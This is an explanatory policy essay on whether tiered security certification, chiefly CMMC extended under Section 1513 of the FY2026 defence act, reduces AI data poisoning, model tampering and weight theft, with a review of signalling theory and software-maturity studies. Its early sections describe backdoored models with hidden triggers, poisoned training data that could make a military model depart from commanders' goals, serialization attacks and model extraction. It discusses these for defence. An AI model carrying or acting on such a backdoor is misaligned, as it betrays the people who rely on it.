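# Does tiered compliance certification reduce AI supply chain and tampering risk?

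## Tiered certification and the AI risks it is meant to reduce

Tiered certification lets a buyer judge the security of suppliers it cannot inspect one by one. An assessor checks which security measures from a published list a supplier has in place. These measures, called controls, include multi-factor login and access logging. The assessor then awards one of several levels, and the buyer asks for a higher level when more is at stake. Such schemes were developed for office networks and conventional software. In December 2025, the US Congress told the Department of Defense to extend one of them to the artificial intelligence it buys.

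Three of the dangers Congress had in mind matter most here. Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Model tampering means altering a model, or the code and hardware that produce or run it, without authorisation. Weight theft means copying a model's weights without authorisation. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The existing scheme is meant for something closer to a hacker stealing a set of engineering drawings, which is not quite the same as any of these.

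### From standard to certificate

The scheme Congress picked is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Department of Defense (since September 2025 also the "Department of War") applies to its contractors. It was created because the department mostly took contractors' word that they met its security requirements. Contractors holding sensitive government information already had to follow Special Publication 800-171, a set of security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but government staff verified compliance only in some cases, according to the notice of the final CMMC rule, the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). Checking every company would be a large job, as the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Model Overview* (2024) counts more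 than 220,000 in the defence industrial base.

CMMC Level 1 certification is based on 15 basic requirements from federal purchasing rules. Level 2 uses the 110 requirements in NIST's publication, and Level 3 adds 24 from a companion volume that NIST wrote to address skilled and persistent attackers. Most of the requirements are short and concrete. At Level 1, a contractor must limit access to authorised users. Level 2 adds multi-factor login, audit logs that trace each action to a person, and a separation of duties, so that a malicious employee would need an accomplice. At Level 3, the contractor must also run automated tools that find misconfigured or unauthorised components and remove or quarantine them.

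A contractor can seek certification at a given level for its whole network or only for an enclave, the separated part that holds the sensitive information. If it chooses an enclave, the certificate also covers systems that protect the enclave or that the contractor has not isolated from it, but nothing else.

The assessor then works through the requirements inside that boundary. Each requirement breaks down into assessment objectives, and the contractor meets it only by meeting every objective that applies. The programme's regulation, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (eCFR, 2024), defines an assessment as testing whether controls work as intended and are "producing the desired outcome with respect to meeting the security requirements". That outcome is conformity with the standard, and the assessor does not examine whether conformity leads to fewer intrusions.

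A contractor that scores high enough receives a CMMC status. At Level 2, a contractor that falls somewhat short can receive a conditional status if it has a written plan to close the gaps, which it must then do within 180 days. Level 1 allows no gaps. The result goes into a government database of supplier performance, and a senior company official must affirm every year that the company still complies. Under the Department of War's rules, a Level 1 self-assessment lasts one year and a Level 2 status lasts three, but a Level 2 status lapses early if the company misses a yearly affirmation.

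| Level | Information it protects | Requirements | Who assesses | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information: non-public material that a contractor receives or produces under a contract | 15 | The contractor | Every year |
| 2 (self) | Controlled unclassified information: unclassified material subject to safeguards in law or government policy | 110 | The contractor | Every three years |
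| 2 (third party) | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An outside assessor that the contractor hires | Every three years |
| 3 | Controlled unclassified information that needs protection from advanced attackers | The 110 of Level 2, plus 24 | The department's own assessment centre | Every three years |

The official in charge of a purchase decides which row applies, based on the kind of information the contractor will handle. Two rows have the same 110 requirements and differ only in whether the contractor assesses itself, by stating which controls it meets, or a third-party firm assesses it. NASA SEWP, a federal purchasing programme, tells contractors that they can find an assessor on an online marketplace, so the contractor chooses and pays the firm that will judge it. There are some safeguards. Under the eCFR text, an assessor firm must itself undergo a Level 2 assessment by the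 government centre and must keep its assessment records for six years. Only the government centre assesses Level 3, and it accepts only contractors that already hold a final Level 2 status from a third party.

For now the department requires only self-assessment, because in July 2026 it suspended the phase that would have made third-party assessment a regular condition of contracts.

### Organisation, process and product

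CMMC certifies an organisation for a particular part of its network. Other certificates apply to different kinds of things, and the difference matters a good deal for AI.

Some tiered schemes certify a process, usually with a maturity model, whose levels describe how well an organisation's processes are defined, managed and measured. The best-known example is the Capability Maturity Model for software development. A software company at the top level has shown that it plans, measures and corrects its work systematically, but not that any given program is free of flaws. CMMC's levels are now based on security requirements rather than on how processes are managed, although its name still includes "maturity".

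Other schemes certify a product. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, a laboratory examines a particular version of a device or program against a stated set of security claims. The certificate applies to that version, and a buyer can learn little from it about the network of the company that made the product.

A certificate can cover an AI model, the process that produced it, or the organisation that developed it, and each kind can be accurate while the model is unsafe. A developer with a well-defended network could train a model on a poisoned public dataset. The network's certificate would be correct, but the model would still carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A laboratory could also test a model's behaviour thoroughly without learning anything about how easily an intruder could copy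 its weights.

### Where poisoning, tampering and theft can occur

A model's supply chain begins with data. Developers gather text, images and records from the public web, vendors and their own customers, usually more than anyone could read. In *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the law firm Crowell describes poisoning as contamination that leads a model to misclassify information or give biased output, or that embeds hidden vulnerabilities in it. The attacker may be an outsider who edits a source that the developer later collects, or an insider who adds examples to a curated set. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, warns of a more troubling case for military users in *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), where someone could poison training data so that a trigger makes the model depart from its commanders' goals. Defending against these attacks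 requires provenance, a record of where data, code or a model came from and who changed it.

Many developers download the weights of an existing model and adapt it with further training on a smaller dataset. A backdoor in the original model may survive this adaptation, and the second developer may not have access to the original training data to check for it. The downloaded file can also be dangerous to open, because some formats allow a saved model to contain code that runs when someone loads it. Security specialists call this a serialization attack, and Congress lists it among AI-specific threats in a related provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

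Besides its weights, a model relies on ordinary software libraries to handle data, run the training and serve the finished model. Volunteers and companies around the world maintain much of this software. In its draft text for *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the House Armed Services Committee voiced concern that the department lacks sufficient visibility into the origins, maintenance and security of the open-source software it depends on. Someone who alters one of these libraries can tamper with a model without touching its data, as can an employee with permission to change the training code or a supplier of compromised hardware.

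A trained model's weights are stored in one or more files, which a thief can copy from any place that holds them. These places may include the training cluster, backups, a cloud host and a customer's own servers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Section 6601 of the act directs the head of the National Security Agency to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation-states. Model extraction is a related threat in which the attacker sends a model many queries and trains an imitation on the answers. The attacker does not need to copy the weights, and in the access log the queries may look like heavy use by an ordinary customer.

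AI systems remain exposed after deployment. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) notes that an AI system's life cycle is not necessarily linear, since operators may continuously update training data, add new models or change the technical approach while the system is in use. Each update can bring back the risks of the earlier stages. A status that lasts three years could therefore cover many versions of a model that the assessor never saw. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports a similar complaint about CMMC in general from Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, who said it should rely less on point-in-time assessments.

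CMMC's existing requirements fit this chain unevenly. They work best against weight theft, because access limits, multi-factor login, audit logs and monitored remote sessions all make a file harder to copy, whether it holds drawings or weights. They partially address tampering. Level 2 contractors must track, review and approve changes to their systems, and Level 3 contractors must keep an authoritative repository of approved components, which would help against an insider who rewrites training code but not against a backdoor that arrived inside a borrowed model. The requirements are poorly suited to poisoning. None of the 14 families, which cover areas such as access, staff training, maintenance and physical protection, is devoted to the contents of a training set, and an attacker who edits a public web page does not need to get past any of them.

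CMMC also does not cover every supplier in the AI supply chain. It applies to contractors that handle federal contract information or controlled unclassified information, and the weights of a commercial model trained before the department became a customer may be neither. Purchases that consist only of off-the-shelf commercial items are exempt. CMMC obligations pass down to subcontractors that handle the protected information, but maintainers of free software libraries and owners of websites are not subcontractors.

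### Section 1513

Congress addressed part of this gap in Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly defence policy law. The section requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI the department acquires (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework covers the technology itself rather than a category of information. "Covered" technology includes source code, model weights, training methods, the data used in development and the software used to evaluate whether the system is trustworthy. Any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology under an agreement with the department is a covered entity.

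The framework must address supply chain risks, such as counterfeit parts and data poisoning. It must also address adversarial tampering, the unintended exposure or theft of AI systems or data, and insider threats. It must cover training for the department's workforce, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The department must also evaluate commercial platforms for monitoring AI systems. Requirements should be proportional to the harm that would result if someone stole or tampered with the technology.

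The department must, "to the maximum extent feasible", build all this as an extension or augmentation of its existing frameworks, including CMMC, and draw on NIST's publications. That qualification would presumably let it address poisoned data elsewhere if it concluded that an organisation-level certificate cannot deal with the problem. Section 1513 does not require third-party assessors, so an AI tier could rely on self-assessment, paid outsiders or government inspectors to check compliance.

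The department must give priority to the most capable AI systems, those of greatest interest to attackers. The top tier, which has the strictest requirements, must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". These are, broadly, the government systems that handle classified information, intelligence work, or the command of forces and weapons. Even CMMC's highest level, Level 3, is for unclassified information, so the new tier would probably have to sit above it. To the extent feasible, the added requirements should apply to the department's software in general, with some components specific to highly capable AI.

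However, a cost-benefit clause requires the department, when it writes the requirements into procurement rules, to weigh the cost of slowing the development and deployment of AI against the benefit of reducing security risks. The department must also tailor the requirements narrowly to the technology and to what each company does with it, so that a firm that only hosts a model would not face the rules for a firm that trains one. Because the clause sets no weights, officials could use it to justify either a light or a heavy framework, depending on whether they worry more about delay or theft.

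Such weighing is also hard without an estimate of the benefit, so it is important that the section requires the implementation plan to provide "metrics for measuring progress and effectiveness". Progress is easy to measure, for instance by counting the contractors that hold a given level, but measuring effectiveness would require some count of poisonings, tamperings and thefts, or a convincing substitute, and Congress did not say what to use. The House committee's draft for fiscal 2027 includes a programme to report and track AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, which could supply part of such a count if it became law.

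### Implementation so far

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, as Crowell noted in January 2026. Its only deadline is for an update to the congressional defence committees, due within 180 days of enactment, by 16 June 2026. *Binders won't stop bullets*, a Washington Examiner commentary from that summer, observes that the date has passed and argues that the substance of the framework now matters more than the update. Neither the update nor the framework appears to be public. The lack of a published update is weak evidence of inaction, because the department owed the update to the committees and not to the public.

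Extending CMMC as Section 1513 requires may take a while. CMMC itself began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020, and its first phase started only in November 2025. The department is also now reworking the scheme. In late October 2026, the task force in charge of that review was still setting out short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

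Observers differ on how willing the department is to do this work. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast the section's balancing test with a January 2026 strategy memo in which Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins". They expect the department to lean towards speed and think Congress may have to persist to get a rigorous analysis. The legal publication Lawfare sees AI security as one safety-related area where Congress and the Pentagon seem to agree, since Hegseth has also made secure use a core part of what the department means by responsible AI. Both readings could be right, because the department could want secure AI but dislike certification as a way to get it.

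### Prediction, cause and transfer

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for Section 1513, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that procurement requirements give vendors a market incentive to design for security and establish baseline protection against model theft and data poisoning. This mechanism is plausible, but judging it requires separating three questions that are easily confused.

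One question is whether a certificate predicts lower risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 in 100 certified contractors suffer a breach in a given year, compared with 4 in 100 uncertified ones. A buyer choosing between two otherwise similar bidders could reasonably prefer the certified one, whatever the reason for the difference.

The certificate may not cause the lower risk. The contractors that sought it may already have had larger security teams, in which case the gap is a selection effect, a difference between certified and uncertified firms that existed before certification. The gap can also understate the benefit of certification. Under adverse selection, the less trustworthy firms are the ones that seek a certificate, so a scheme that does some good could look useless or even harmful. For a government that wants to make certification compulsory, the causal question matters most.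 If certificates merely identify firms that were already careful, requiring them of everyone would add cost without making the careless firms safer, though it might reduce risk by shutting some of them out of contracts.

Either result may not carry over to AI, because nearly all the experience with certificates comes from conventional systems, where the usual harm is an intrusion or a software flaw. A finding about access controls would probably transfer fairly well to weight theft, since weights are files on a network, although the thieves may be more capable than those a typical contractor faces. It would transfer much less well to poisoning, where the attacker may never enter the supplier's systems. Outcomes are also harder to observe with AI. A company often learns of a breach because stolen records turn up for sale or its machines stop working, but a model with a backdoor can behave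 normally until someone supplies the trigger. A low count of incidents among certified AI suppliers might therefore mean either that their defences work or that attacks have not yet been noticed.

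## How certified firms can differ without certification being the cause

A certificate could lower the risk of a breach in at least three ways, and each works only under certain conditions.

The most direct way certification could reduce breaches is by getting firms to add controls in order to pass. This works only if the firm lacked the controls and was not about to add them anyway, the assessor can tell a working control from a document describing one, and the control stops attacks that the firm actually faces. In an impact evaluation of Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for five basic technical controls, the UK government found that users thought it highly likely they would have put the controls in place without the certificate. The evaluation cautions that these users may be more security-minded than most firms, or overconfident.

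A certificate can also help buyers avoid weak suppliers. This lowers the buyer's risk even if no supplier changes, provided that the certificate goes mainly to better suppliers and that buyers act on it. Many buyers pay little attention to supplier security. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 15% of all businesses and 48% of large ones review the risks posed by their immediate suppliers. A government can act on the certificate by refusing contracts to uncertified firms, but those firms may sell to other buyers, who then take on the risk.

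Finally, the prospect of losing a certificate can give a firm a reason to keep its controls working. In the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which interviews the same organisations repeatedly, 23% of those that reported having all five Cyber Essentials controls at one interview no longer did at a later one, though some of that change may come from people answering differently. A certificate can slow this decay only if the firm expects someone to notice a lapse and would lose something valuable as a result.

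### What makes a certificate informative

Economists use signalling models to study whether the better firms are the ones that get certified. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) introduced the basic model, in which workers acquire education to show employers that they are productive. The model applies to suppliers with little change. Suppose a careless supplier is worth 1 to a buyer and a careful one is worth 2. The buyer cannot tell them apart, so it pays 2 to any supplier with a certificate and 1 to any without. The certificate costs a careless supplier *c* and a careful one *c*/2, because the careful supplier already runs most of the required controls.

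A careless supplier does not apply if 2 − *c* is less than 1, that is, if *c* exceeds 1. A careful supplier applies if 2 − *c*/2 is more than 1, that is, if *c* is below 2. When *c* is between 1 and 2, only careful suppliers hold the certificate, so the buyer can rely on it completely.

Nothing in this example makes any supplier more careful. Education in Spence's version does not raise a worker's productivity, yet it predicts productivity perfectly. Raising *c* from 1.1 to 1.9 makes careful suppliers pay more without improving the sorting. A buyer may therefore learn no more from a longer list of requirements than from a shorter one.

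A certificate can distinguish careful suppliers from careless ones only if it costs the careless ones more. If both paid the same, they would make the same choice. Much of the cost, such as fees and paperwork, probably falls about equally on both, and an assessor who overlooks gaps lowers the cost for careless firms. Even if careless firms pay more, the certificate may not separate the two groups if its levels are too far apart. Spence describes a case with only two amounts of education on offer, one too low to separate the groups and the other too high for anyone to choose. A scheme with three levels could have the same problem.

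Uninformative certificates can also persist. If buyers assume that any supplier without a certificate is careless, every supplier has a reason to get one if the cost is low enough, which in the example means below 0.5 when there are equal numbers of careful and careless suppliers. Every supplier then holds the certificate, so buyers never meet an uncertified supplier who would prove them wrong.

Spence also points out that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because its cost may be related to one ability but not another. Likewise, CMMC could be a fair signal of how well a firm protects against weight theft but a poor signal of how well it protects against data poisoning, since a disciplined network team makes it cheaper to pass and careful sourcing of training data does not.

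### Adverse selection and hidden failures

Adverse selection occurs when the cost condition fails so badly that worse firms obtain the certificate more often than better ones. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) uses Bayes' rule to show that a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy firms are more likely to obtain it than untrustworthy ones. Untrustworthy firms may want it more because buyers are more suspicious of them, and a certifier that checks little will not stop them. Edelman reports adverse selection in one privacy seal for websites.

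Edelman argues that buyers keep believing such a certificate because some are naive and others learn slowly. This lets later, worse members profit from the reputation that trustworthy early members built. If so, the quality of certified firms should decline over time, and favourable findings from a scheme's first years may not hold later.

Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, model sellers who can apply to a demanding certifier, fail in secret, and then obtain a lower-tier certificate elsewhere. Buyers suspect that lower-tier sellers are rejects. This stigma gives sellers more reason to try the top tier first, so more of those in the lower tier really are rejects. A study that compares tiers may therefore be comparing firms that passed a hard test with firms that failed it. Comparisons of CMMC levels also have a bias in the other direction. The contract determines the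 level, so Level 3 firms hold information that attracts more capable attackers, and they could suffer more intrusions despite better defences.

### A 66% difference with no causal effect

Selection alone can produce a large difference in breach rates between certified and uncertified firms. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 firms are careful and have a 2% chance of a breach each year, and the other 500 are careless and have a 10% chance. Suppose also that certification doesn't change any firm's security, but 80% of the careful firms obtain it and only 10% of the careless ones do.

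| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Expected breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 400 | 50 | 8 + 5 = 13 | 2.9% |
| Uncertified | 100 | 450 | 2 + 45 = 47 | 8.5% |

Certified firms have a breach rate 66% lower than that of uncertified firms. But if a government required all 1,000 firms to certify, there would still be 60 breaches a year.

Adverse selection can make certified firms look worse even if certification reduces risk. If 20% of careful firms and 60% of careless ones obtain the certificate, the certified firms have an average risk of 8% before certification has any effect, against 4.7% for the rest. If certification then cuts every holder's risk by a quarter, their average falls to 6%, still above the 4.7% for uncertified firms.

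Business size causes a similar distortion in real data. DSIT's survey found that 35% of large businesses hold Cyber Essentials, compared with 5% of all businesses. It also found that 69% of large businesses report a breach or attack, compared with 42% of the smallest. A study that ignored size could easily attribute the higher rate of reported breaches or attacks to certification.

Firms also often buy security after an attack. In the UK longitudinal survey, organisations that had suffered a harmful incident before their first interview later gained the full set of five controls at 2.5 times the rate at which they lost it. For organisations with no incident, the ratio was only 1.1. Adherence to a recognised standard did not differ significantly between these groups. Reverse causation may therefore be a greater problem for studies of controls than for studies of certificates.

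*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, found that correcting for timing changed the sign of the estimated effect of security controls. The study used 993 Israeli firms' answers to an official survey about 20 controls. In a simple regression, each additional control was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of having had to handle an incident in the past year. After the correction, each additional control lowered that chance by 4.7 points, although the estimate is imprecise (p = 0.09).

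### Firms that look harder find more

All these examples assume that firms know about their breaches. Suppose instead that 6% of both certified and uncertified firms suffer a breach, but certified firms detect 90% of theirs and uncertified firms only 50%. Certified firms will report a rate of 5.4% and uncertified firms 3%, so certification appears harmful when it has only improved detection. With these detection rates, certification would have to prevent about 44% of breaches before certified firms reported a lower rate than uncertified ones.

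The detection rates above are invented, but the problem is real. Ipsos' *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2022* (2022) concluded that better security helps firms identify more attacks, and that less mature firms may be under-reporting. When the share of businesses reporting breaches or attacks fell from 39% to 32% a year later, the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2023* (2023) suggested that smaller firms might be doing less monitoring and logging. Certification may itself improve detection. According to Computer Weekly's *Government hails Cyber Essentials success*, 64% of Cyber Essentials users agreed that the scheme makes them better able to identify common attacks.

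Researchers can try to correct for firms that cannot detect attacks or will not admit to them. Biancotti (2017), in *Cyber attacks*, found that 30.3% of Italian firms reported damage from an attack within a year, and estimated that the share was 45.2% after this correction. A correction that large could reverse many comparisons between certified and uncertified firms.

### Targets and attackers

A certificate can also become a weaker predictor of breaches once buyers require it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when people have a reason to aim for it. In the worked example, suppose a government makes certification a condition of contracts, and the share of careless firms that obtain it rises from 10% to 60%. These firms install what the assessor checks and neglect everything else, so their breach rate stays at 10%. The certified group's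 rate rises from 2.9% to 5.4%, while the uncertified group's falls to 7.3%. The gap shrinks from 66% to 26%, even though the standard and the assessors have not changed. Results from a voluntary scheme may therefore overstate how well a compulsory one would predict breaches.

Checklists are also less effective against attackers than against accidental software defects, because attackers can adapt. If a program can fail in ten equally likely ways and a checklist removes eight, accidental failures fall by 80%. An attacker who can read the checklist will use one of the two remaining ways, and if those are just as easy, the checklist gives no protection. Most attackers adapt to some extent, but not fully. A criminal who tries one trick on thousands of firms may give up when it fails, whereas an intelligence service that wants a particular model's weights will probably keep looking. Someone who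 plants a backdoor can likewise choose a trigger that the published tests do not cover.

Attackers can also use public certificates to decide which firms to avoid. Imagine 1,000 firms, half of them certified, with 30 breaches in each half. If attackers shift 10 of their breaches from certified firms to uncertified ones, the breach rates become 4% for certified firms and 8% for the others. Certification has caused this difference, but there are still 60 breaches in total, so society as a whole does not benefit.

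### Which study designs deserve more trust

These problems suggest a rough ranking of study designs, from strongest to weakest.

| Design | What it deals with | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery decides which firms certify, or which receive help to do so | Selection, size and timing | Unequal detection; attackers who move to uncertified firms |
| An outside rule decides, such as a contract-value threshold or a staggered start date | The same, for firms close to the threshold or date | Firms that arrange to fall on one side; the problems of a lottery |
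| Researchers follow certified and uncertified firms over time, or use a statistical instrument | Stable differences between firms, or reverse causation | Changes that coincide with certification; an instrument that affects breaches by another route |
| Researchers compare firms once, adjusting for size, sector and past incidents | Differences that they measured | Care and competence, which are hard to measure |
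| Researchers compare raw rates, or study only certified firms | Very little | All of the above |

An instrument is a variable that affects how many controls a firm has but has no other connection with its breaches. Gandal and colleagues used as their instrument firms' statements that they had fully implemented government guidance from 2017, well before the incidents. They interpret this as a sign of vigilance and assume that vigilance reduces incidents only through the controls. That is debatable, since a vigilant firm may also respond faster to warnings or train its staff better. They also assume that attackers cannot see most of a firm's precautions. This is reasonable for an internal policy but not for a public certificate, so the method would be harder to apply to certification.

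In a study that follows only certified firms, a drop in incidents after certification can be due to chance. In the UK longitudinal survey, 57% of organisations with a harmful incident at the first interview also reported one at the second, compared with 16% of those that had started with no incident. Past incidents therefore predict future ones, but 43% of the first group reported no harmful incident the second time. If firms tend to certify after a bad year, many will have a better next year even if certification has no effect.

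Lotteries are the best protection against selection, but they need many firms because breaches are uncommon. If certification cut the yearly breach rate from 6% to 4%, a trial would need roughly 1,900 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. To detect displacement, researchers would have to randomise whole sectors or regions and count breaches among uncertified firms too.

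How a study counts breaches can matter as much as its design. Even if certification were assigned perfectly at random, relying on firms' own reports could make a useful certificate look harmful, because certified firms would notice more breaches. Outside measurements, such as simulated attacks on both certified and uncertified firms, avoid this problem. These tests should include attack methods that the certification checklist doesn't mention, or they will mostly measure whether firms followed the checklist.

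## Studies of certification levels and software quality

Software defects are easier to study than breaches because a single firm can log thousands of them during ordinary work. Researchers have used these records to test whether higher certification levels are associated with better software. They have studied both maturity models, which grade how a firm works, and schemes that grade a product. Most of the defects are accidental, so the findings apply only indirectly to attempts to poison, alter or steal AI models.

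### The five maturity levels

A firm at level 1 of the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) has no consistent process and depends on the skill and heroics of its staff. At level 2 it manages the plans and commitments of each project. At level 3 it has common processes, training and measurements, so that staff can apply lessons from one project to another. Level 4 firms use statistics to find unusual results and remove their causes, and level 5 firms also use statistics to improve the normal process. In 2002 Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI) replaced the original model and kept the five levels.

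*An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005) collects early reports of how many defects remained in software from firms at each level. The figures below come from two of these reports, one by Jones and one by Krasner. A function point is a unit of software size based on what the program does for its users.

| Level | Delivered defects per function point (Jones) | Shipped defects per 1,000 lines of code (Krasner) |
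|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Both series fall from each level to the next, but between levels 1 and 5 Jones's figures fall 15-fold and Krasner's 60-fold. Raw figures like these cannot separate the effect of a level from the kind of firm that reaches it. Krasner's figures date from 1990, three years before version 1.1 of the model, so some of the upper-level figures may be projections.

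### One firm's climb to level 5

Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time and Effort in Software Product Development*, studied 30 products from one large information technology company to avoid differences between firms. Products built at higher levels of maturity had higher quality, which two of the three authors later described as a fall in defect rates. Higher maturity took extra development effort, but higher-quality products took less time and effort to finish, presumably because developers had less to redo, and this saving outweighed the extra effort.

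If the same trade-off held for AI, a strict process standard would not have to cause the slower development that the Department of Defense must weigh under Section 1513. But the time saved is time developers would have spent fixing mistakes they found, so the standard would save none on a backdoor in a model that its developer never notices.

*Process Maturity and Software Quality* (Harter and Slaughter, 2000) gives more detail on what appears to be the same company. It measured the quality of 31 to 33 products, built over 12 years, during development, at customer acceptance and in use. Quality rose with maturity at every stage, but the direct evidence is weaker at each later stage. The estimated effect is 4.1 times its standard error in development, 2.1 times at acceptance and 1.6 times in use (one-tailed p = 0.058).

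Quality also carried over from each stage to the next. Multiplying the published coefficients along this chain suggests that about half of maturity's effect on quality in use comes through the earlier stages. Harter and Slaughter conclude that developers have to design quality in and cannot add it by testing at the end. Some products may instead have been easier to build and so did well at every stage.

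Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2012), in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, asked whether severe defects fell too. They analysed 7,545 defects in an inventory management system of 7.7 million lines of code, which one firm built for one customer over 20 years. The firm rose from level 1 to level 3 in 12 years, slipped to level 2, recovered and ended at level 5. Outside teams assessed the firm's level. To reach a level, a firm must follow most, but not necessarily all, of the practices listed for it. A defect counted as severe if it stopped the program or made a major function fail.

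The table gives the share of defects that their statistical model predicts would be severe. "Complex" projects are half a standard deviation above average complexity, and "simple" projects are half a standard deviation below it.

| Where the defect appeared | Project | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In development | Simple | 61% | 61% | 60% |
| In development | Average | 64% | 58% | 53% |
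| In development | Complex | 66% | 56% | 45% |
| In use | Simple | 77% | 58% | 37% |
| In use | Average | 80% | 54% | 26% |
| In use | Complex | 83% | 50% | 17% |

At higher maturity levels, severe defects made up a much smaller share of the defects users found, especially in complex software. The effect is smaller and less certain for defects found during development. Their severity has almost no raw correlation with maturity (−0.009), and the estimated effect is statistically significant only when the model lets it vary with each project's size, complexity and clarity.

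The predicted share of severe defects in development fell from 64% at level 1 to 47% at level 5 when the customer's requirements were clear, but only from 63% to 59% when they were ambiguous. AI developers may therefore gain less from a disciplined process, because they often cannot write down exactly how a model should behave. For software in use, however, ambiguity made no significant difference to the benefit.

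The share of defects that are severe would also fall if testers began to log more trivial ones, so a falling share does not by itself mean fewer severe defects. Harter and colleagues rely on the earlier finding that defects fell overall. Even when the total falls, severe defects may fall more slowly than the rest. Harter and colleagues cite an improvement programme at Hewlett-Packard that cut defect density sixfold in nine years but critical and serious defects only 2.5-fold, so severe defects became a larger part of the total.

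The study also contains far fewer independent comparisons than defects, because the firm changed level only a few times. All the level 5 data come from the final years studied, when the developers knew the system better and may have had better tools. The researchers checked whether team experience, turnover or team size explained the result and found no significant effect from any of them. They had no second firm that stayed at level 1 over the same years, which would have shown how much defects fall with time alone.

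### The part played by individual programmers

A firm's apparent maturity may partly reflect the ability of the people it hires. Paulk, who helped write the CMM, studied this with data from the Personal Software Process, a course that applies the model's ideas to individuals. Each student writes up to ten programs, gradually adding practices such as design and code reviews, and records every defect. This produced about 10,000 observations.

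Both ability and discipline mattered. As students moved from ad hoc to disciplined work, the top quarter improved more than twofold and the bottom quarter more than fourfold. The course has no comparison group that wrote the same ten programs without the new practices, so some of the gain may come from repetition.

Years of experience did not significantly predict quality. Harter and colleagues' check on team experience is therefore less reassuring, because a firm could have hired more able programmers as it rose through the levels without any change in their average experience. Comparisons between firms have the same problem. If able programmers prefer well-run companies, researchers will attribute the effect of their ability to the firm's level, and adjusting for years on the job cannot remove the error.

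Paulk also found that people can perform a process consistently without following the recommended practice. For example, programmers might review all their code but read it too fast. A typical guideline for formal peer inspections is to read about 125 lines of code an hour, and no more than 250. Inspections that follow such rules usually find 60% to 90% of defects, compared with about 30% for testing or informal walkthroughs. An assessor who confirms only that reviews took place could therefore award the same level to two firms whose reviews differ greatly in value. Reviews of AI training data could have the same weakness, because a log entry can show that someone approved a dataset but not how closely they examined it.

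### Why comparisons between firms can disagree

Shah, Morisio and Torchiano (2012) compared defect density, the number of defects relative to the size of the software, across 61 projects and found only a small, statistically insignificant difference between CMMI projects and others. This is a reason not to generalize from one firm's results, but it is only weak evidence that maturity has no effect. Even if the projects were evenly divided between the two groups, a sample of 61 would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were large, about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

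Studies that follow one firm over time and studies that compare firms can also disagree when both are right. For example, a firm might cut its defects from 10 per thousand lines to 5 as it moves from level 1 to level 5, while its uncertified competitors have had 5 all along because they hire well or build simpler products. A study of the firm over time would find that its defects halved, but a comparison with its competitors would find no difference.

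Differences in record keeping make comparisons between firms even harder. Paulk cites estimates that programmers introduce from 30 to 110 defects per thousand lines, depending partly on when a firm starts recording them and on how it defines a defect and a line of code. Some firms stop counting at the end of acceptance testing, and others after six months or a year of use. Such differences could easily hide a real effect, and could also make it appear reversed if firms at higher levels record defects that others ignore.

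A study of one firm can use the same definitions throughout. In the 20-year study, the developer and the customer checked each other's defect reports and followed a written procedure for judging severity. But few firms reach level 5 and keep audited records for 20 years. A firm that spent heavily on process improvement and then gave up would not appear in such a study, so the published histories may only show how the certification levels affect firms they suit.

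The evidence therefore makes it plausible that a firm makes fewer serious mistakes when it adopts disciplined processes and actually follows them, especially in large and complex systems. It gives much less reason to think that a buyer can rank unfamiliar suppliers by their process level.

### Assurance levels for products

Product certificates avoid some of these problems because they apply to what the buyer receives. Common Criteria, the international scheme for security products, has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means the evaluation was more thorough, not that the product has more security features.

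*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes how the vendor writes a security target, which states the claims the laboratory will check and sets the scope of the evaluation. The vendor supplies evidence for these claims, and the laboratory adds its own testing and vulnerability analysis. Higher levels require more complete evidence and tests. At the highest level, the vendor must also verify the specification mathematically, but not the code that implements it. A certificate can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

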